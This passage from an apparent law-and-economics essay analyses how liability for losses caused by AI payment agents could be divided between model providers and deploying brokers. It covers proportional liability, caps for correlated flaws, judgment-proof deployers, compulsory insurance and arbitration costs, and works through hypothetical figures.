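None of these rules controls how much the companies use the agent. Under the broad exception, the broker escapes liability once it has made its check, even though its customers still lose $40,000 a year on average. The broker therefore has a reason to send more payments through the agent than it would if it bore those losses itself. Shavell has shown that no liability rule based only on how careful the parties were can control both their care and how much they do.

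An equal split of unexplained losses also ignores how likely each party is to have caused them. In *Uncertainty Over Causation and The Determination of Civil Liability*, Shavell (1983) argues for making each party liable in proportion to the probability that it caused the loss. Suppose model errors create a 2% yearly chance of losing the money and all other causes create a 3% chance. The provider would pay 40% of each unexplained loss, or $400,000. Since such losses happen in 5% of years, it would pay $20,000 a year on average, which equals the average yearly loss its model causes. Under the usual test, in which the more probable cause decides the case, the provider would pay nothing. But unlike an equal split, proportional liability requires a court to know both probabilities.

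### One flaw and thousands of brokers

These calculations treat each accident as separate. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* that if only a few companies develop the most advanced models, one model's failure could affect many applications at once. Giving the provider any large share of liability would then be dangerous.

If 3,000 brokers each have an independent 5% chance of losing $1,000,000 each year, about 150 will lose it in an average year, and the number will usually be between 126 and 174. A provider that bears half of each loss can plan for about $75 million a year and charge each broker $25,000. But if an update makes the model send one $1,000,000 payment from every broker to the wrong account on the same day, the losses total $3 billion. Under the schedule, the provider would owe all of it because the fault is repeatable.

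A cap of $100,000 per customer would limit the provider's payment to $300 million and leave the brokers with $2.7 billion in losses. It would also apply to isolated losses that the provider can easily afford. A limit for each flaw, like a shipowner's limit for each accident, would work better. With a limit of $1 billion, the 3,000 brokers would each recover a third of their loss, or about $333,000, and a single broker with an isolated loss would receive the provider's full share.

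The brokers would still bear $2 billion. The parties would also argue about what counts as one flaw, since a provider facing hundreds of claims would say that they all had the same cause. Reruns on the same version of the model could settle some of these disputes.

The danger of mass losses is also a reason to keep the provider liable up to a high limit. One repair by the provider protects all 3,000 brokers, while each broker's check protects only its own customers. Weil and colleagues propose strict liability for some AI harms, compulsory insurance for certain uses and larger punitive damages where a catastrophe would be too big to insure.

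### Companies that cannot pay

Many small deployers could not repay $1,000,000, which Shavell calls the judgment-proof problem. A broker with $300,000 in assets can lose no more than that, so the check saves the broker at most $3,000 a year, and the broker will not spend $5,000 on it. The customer might recover $300,000 from the broker, plus the provider's capped $100,000 if other creditors do not get that first.

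Such a broker is also unlikely to buy insurance voluntarily. Full cover would cost at least the average loss of $50,000 a year, but the broker itself would bear only $15,000 of that on average because it would go bankrupt before paying the rest.

The customer could try to sue the provider directly, but negligence claims for purely financial loss are difficult. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes extending developers' duty of care to financial injuries when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. That might cover an agent that stole the money, but probably not one that misread an invoice.

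Shavell discusses three remedies:

- The law could require a minimum level of assets, but this would exclude small brokers whose services are worth more than the risk they create.
- It could make a second company with some control over the broker liable for what the broker cannot pay. The provider of a hosted model could then insist on payment limits or proof of insurance before it accepted a customer. The provider of a downloaded model could not.
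- It could make insurance compulsory. This works best if insurers can see what precautions their customers take, because otherwise insured companies may become less careful.

Insurers should be able to check an agent's payment limits and records more easily than they can check whether a driver is paying attention. An insurer that covered the full $1,000,000 could charge $10,000 less to a broker that ran the $5,000 check and $30,000 less for an agent whose model had the safeguard. The second discount would give brokers a reason to choose that model even if its provider was never liable to them. The charter rules leave the provider of the self-hosted model with almost no liability for isolated errors, so this discount may be the only financial pressure on that provider to improve the model.

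A small broker may still be unable to afford the premium of $50,000 a year, or even $10,000 with both precautions in place. If insurers exclude AI losses, as some have asked to do, the broker may not be able to buy cover at all.

### The cost of dividing a loss

A rule that makes one company pay for everything avoids much of the argument about causes. Shavell cites estimates that the American liability system spends a dollar or more on legal and administrative costs for every dollar a victim receives. Gabison and Xian give another reason to make the provider pay, which is that users may be unable to find or correct a model's defects. Economists call the party that can prevent an accident most cheaply the least-cost avoider. But Shavell points out that this idea assumes either party could prevent the accident alone. In this example, the lowest total cost requires both the safeguard and the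 check.

Whether a divided rule is worth its legal costs depends partly on how often accidents happen. Suppose a rule that the provider always pays costs $40,000 a year in total before legal costs. If a dispute under that rule costs $100,000, a 2% annual chance of one adds $2,000. A divided rule that persuades both companies to invest costs $35,000 a year before legal costs and has a 1% annual chance of a dispute. It would be no more expensive overall as long as each dispute cost $700,000 or less.

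This calculation assumes that the companies can predict what a court will decide. If proof is so unreliable that the provider leaves out its safeguard, the total rises to $45,000 and the chance of an expensive dispute to 4%, which is worse than making the provider pay every time. A rule that the provider pays unless the broker skipped a named check avoids most of this risk, because a court would only have to decide whether the broker made the check.

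Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability for AI developers. But if a model clearly fails to perform as safely as people can legitimately expect, he would let the claimant take the case to a jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong. A model that misreads a clear invoice might qualify. He also warns that liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their models. Similarly, a provider that pays more for a repeatable fault than for an isolated error has a reason not to rerun its model after an accident, so a contract should let the broker order the reruns.

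The customer does not have to wait for any of this, because an insurer could repay it and then recover money from the responsible company. Tran (2026) notes in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that insurance can compensate outsiders without settling who in the AI supply chain was at fault.

Current contracts can make even a simple claim not worth bringing. Anthropic's commercial terms send disputes to arbitration and prevent customers from joining a class action. If the 3,000 brokers had similar terms and each arbitration cost a broker $100,000, together they would spend $300 million to recover at most $300 million. A contract could let customers affected by the same fault share one investigation.
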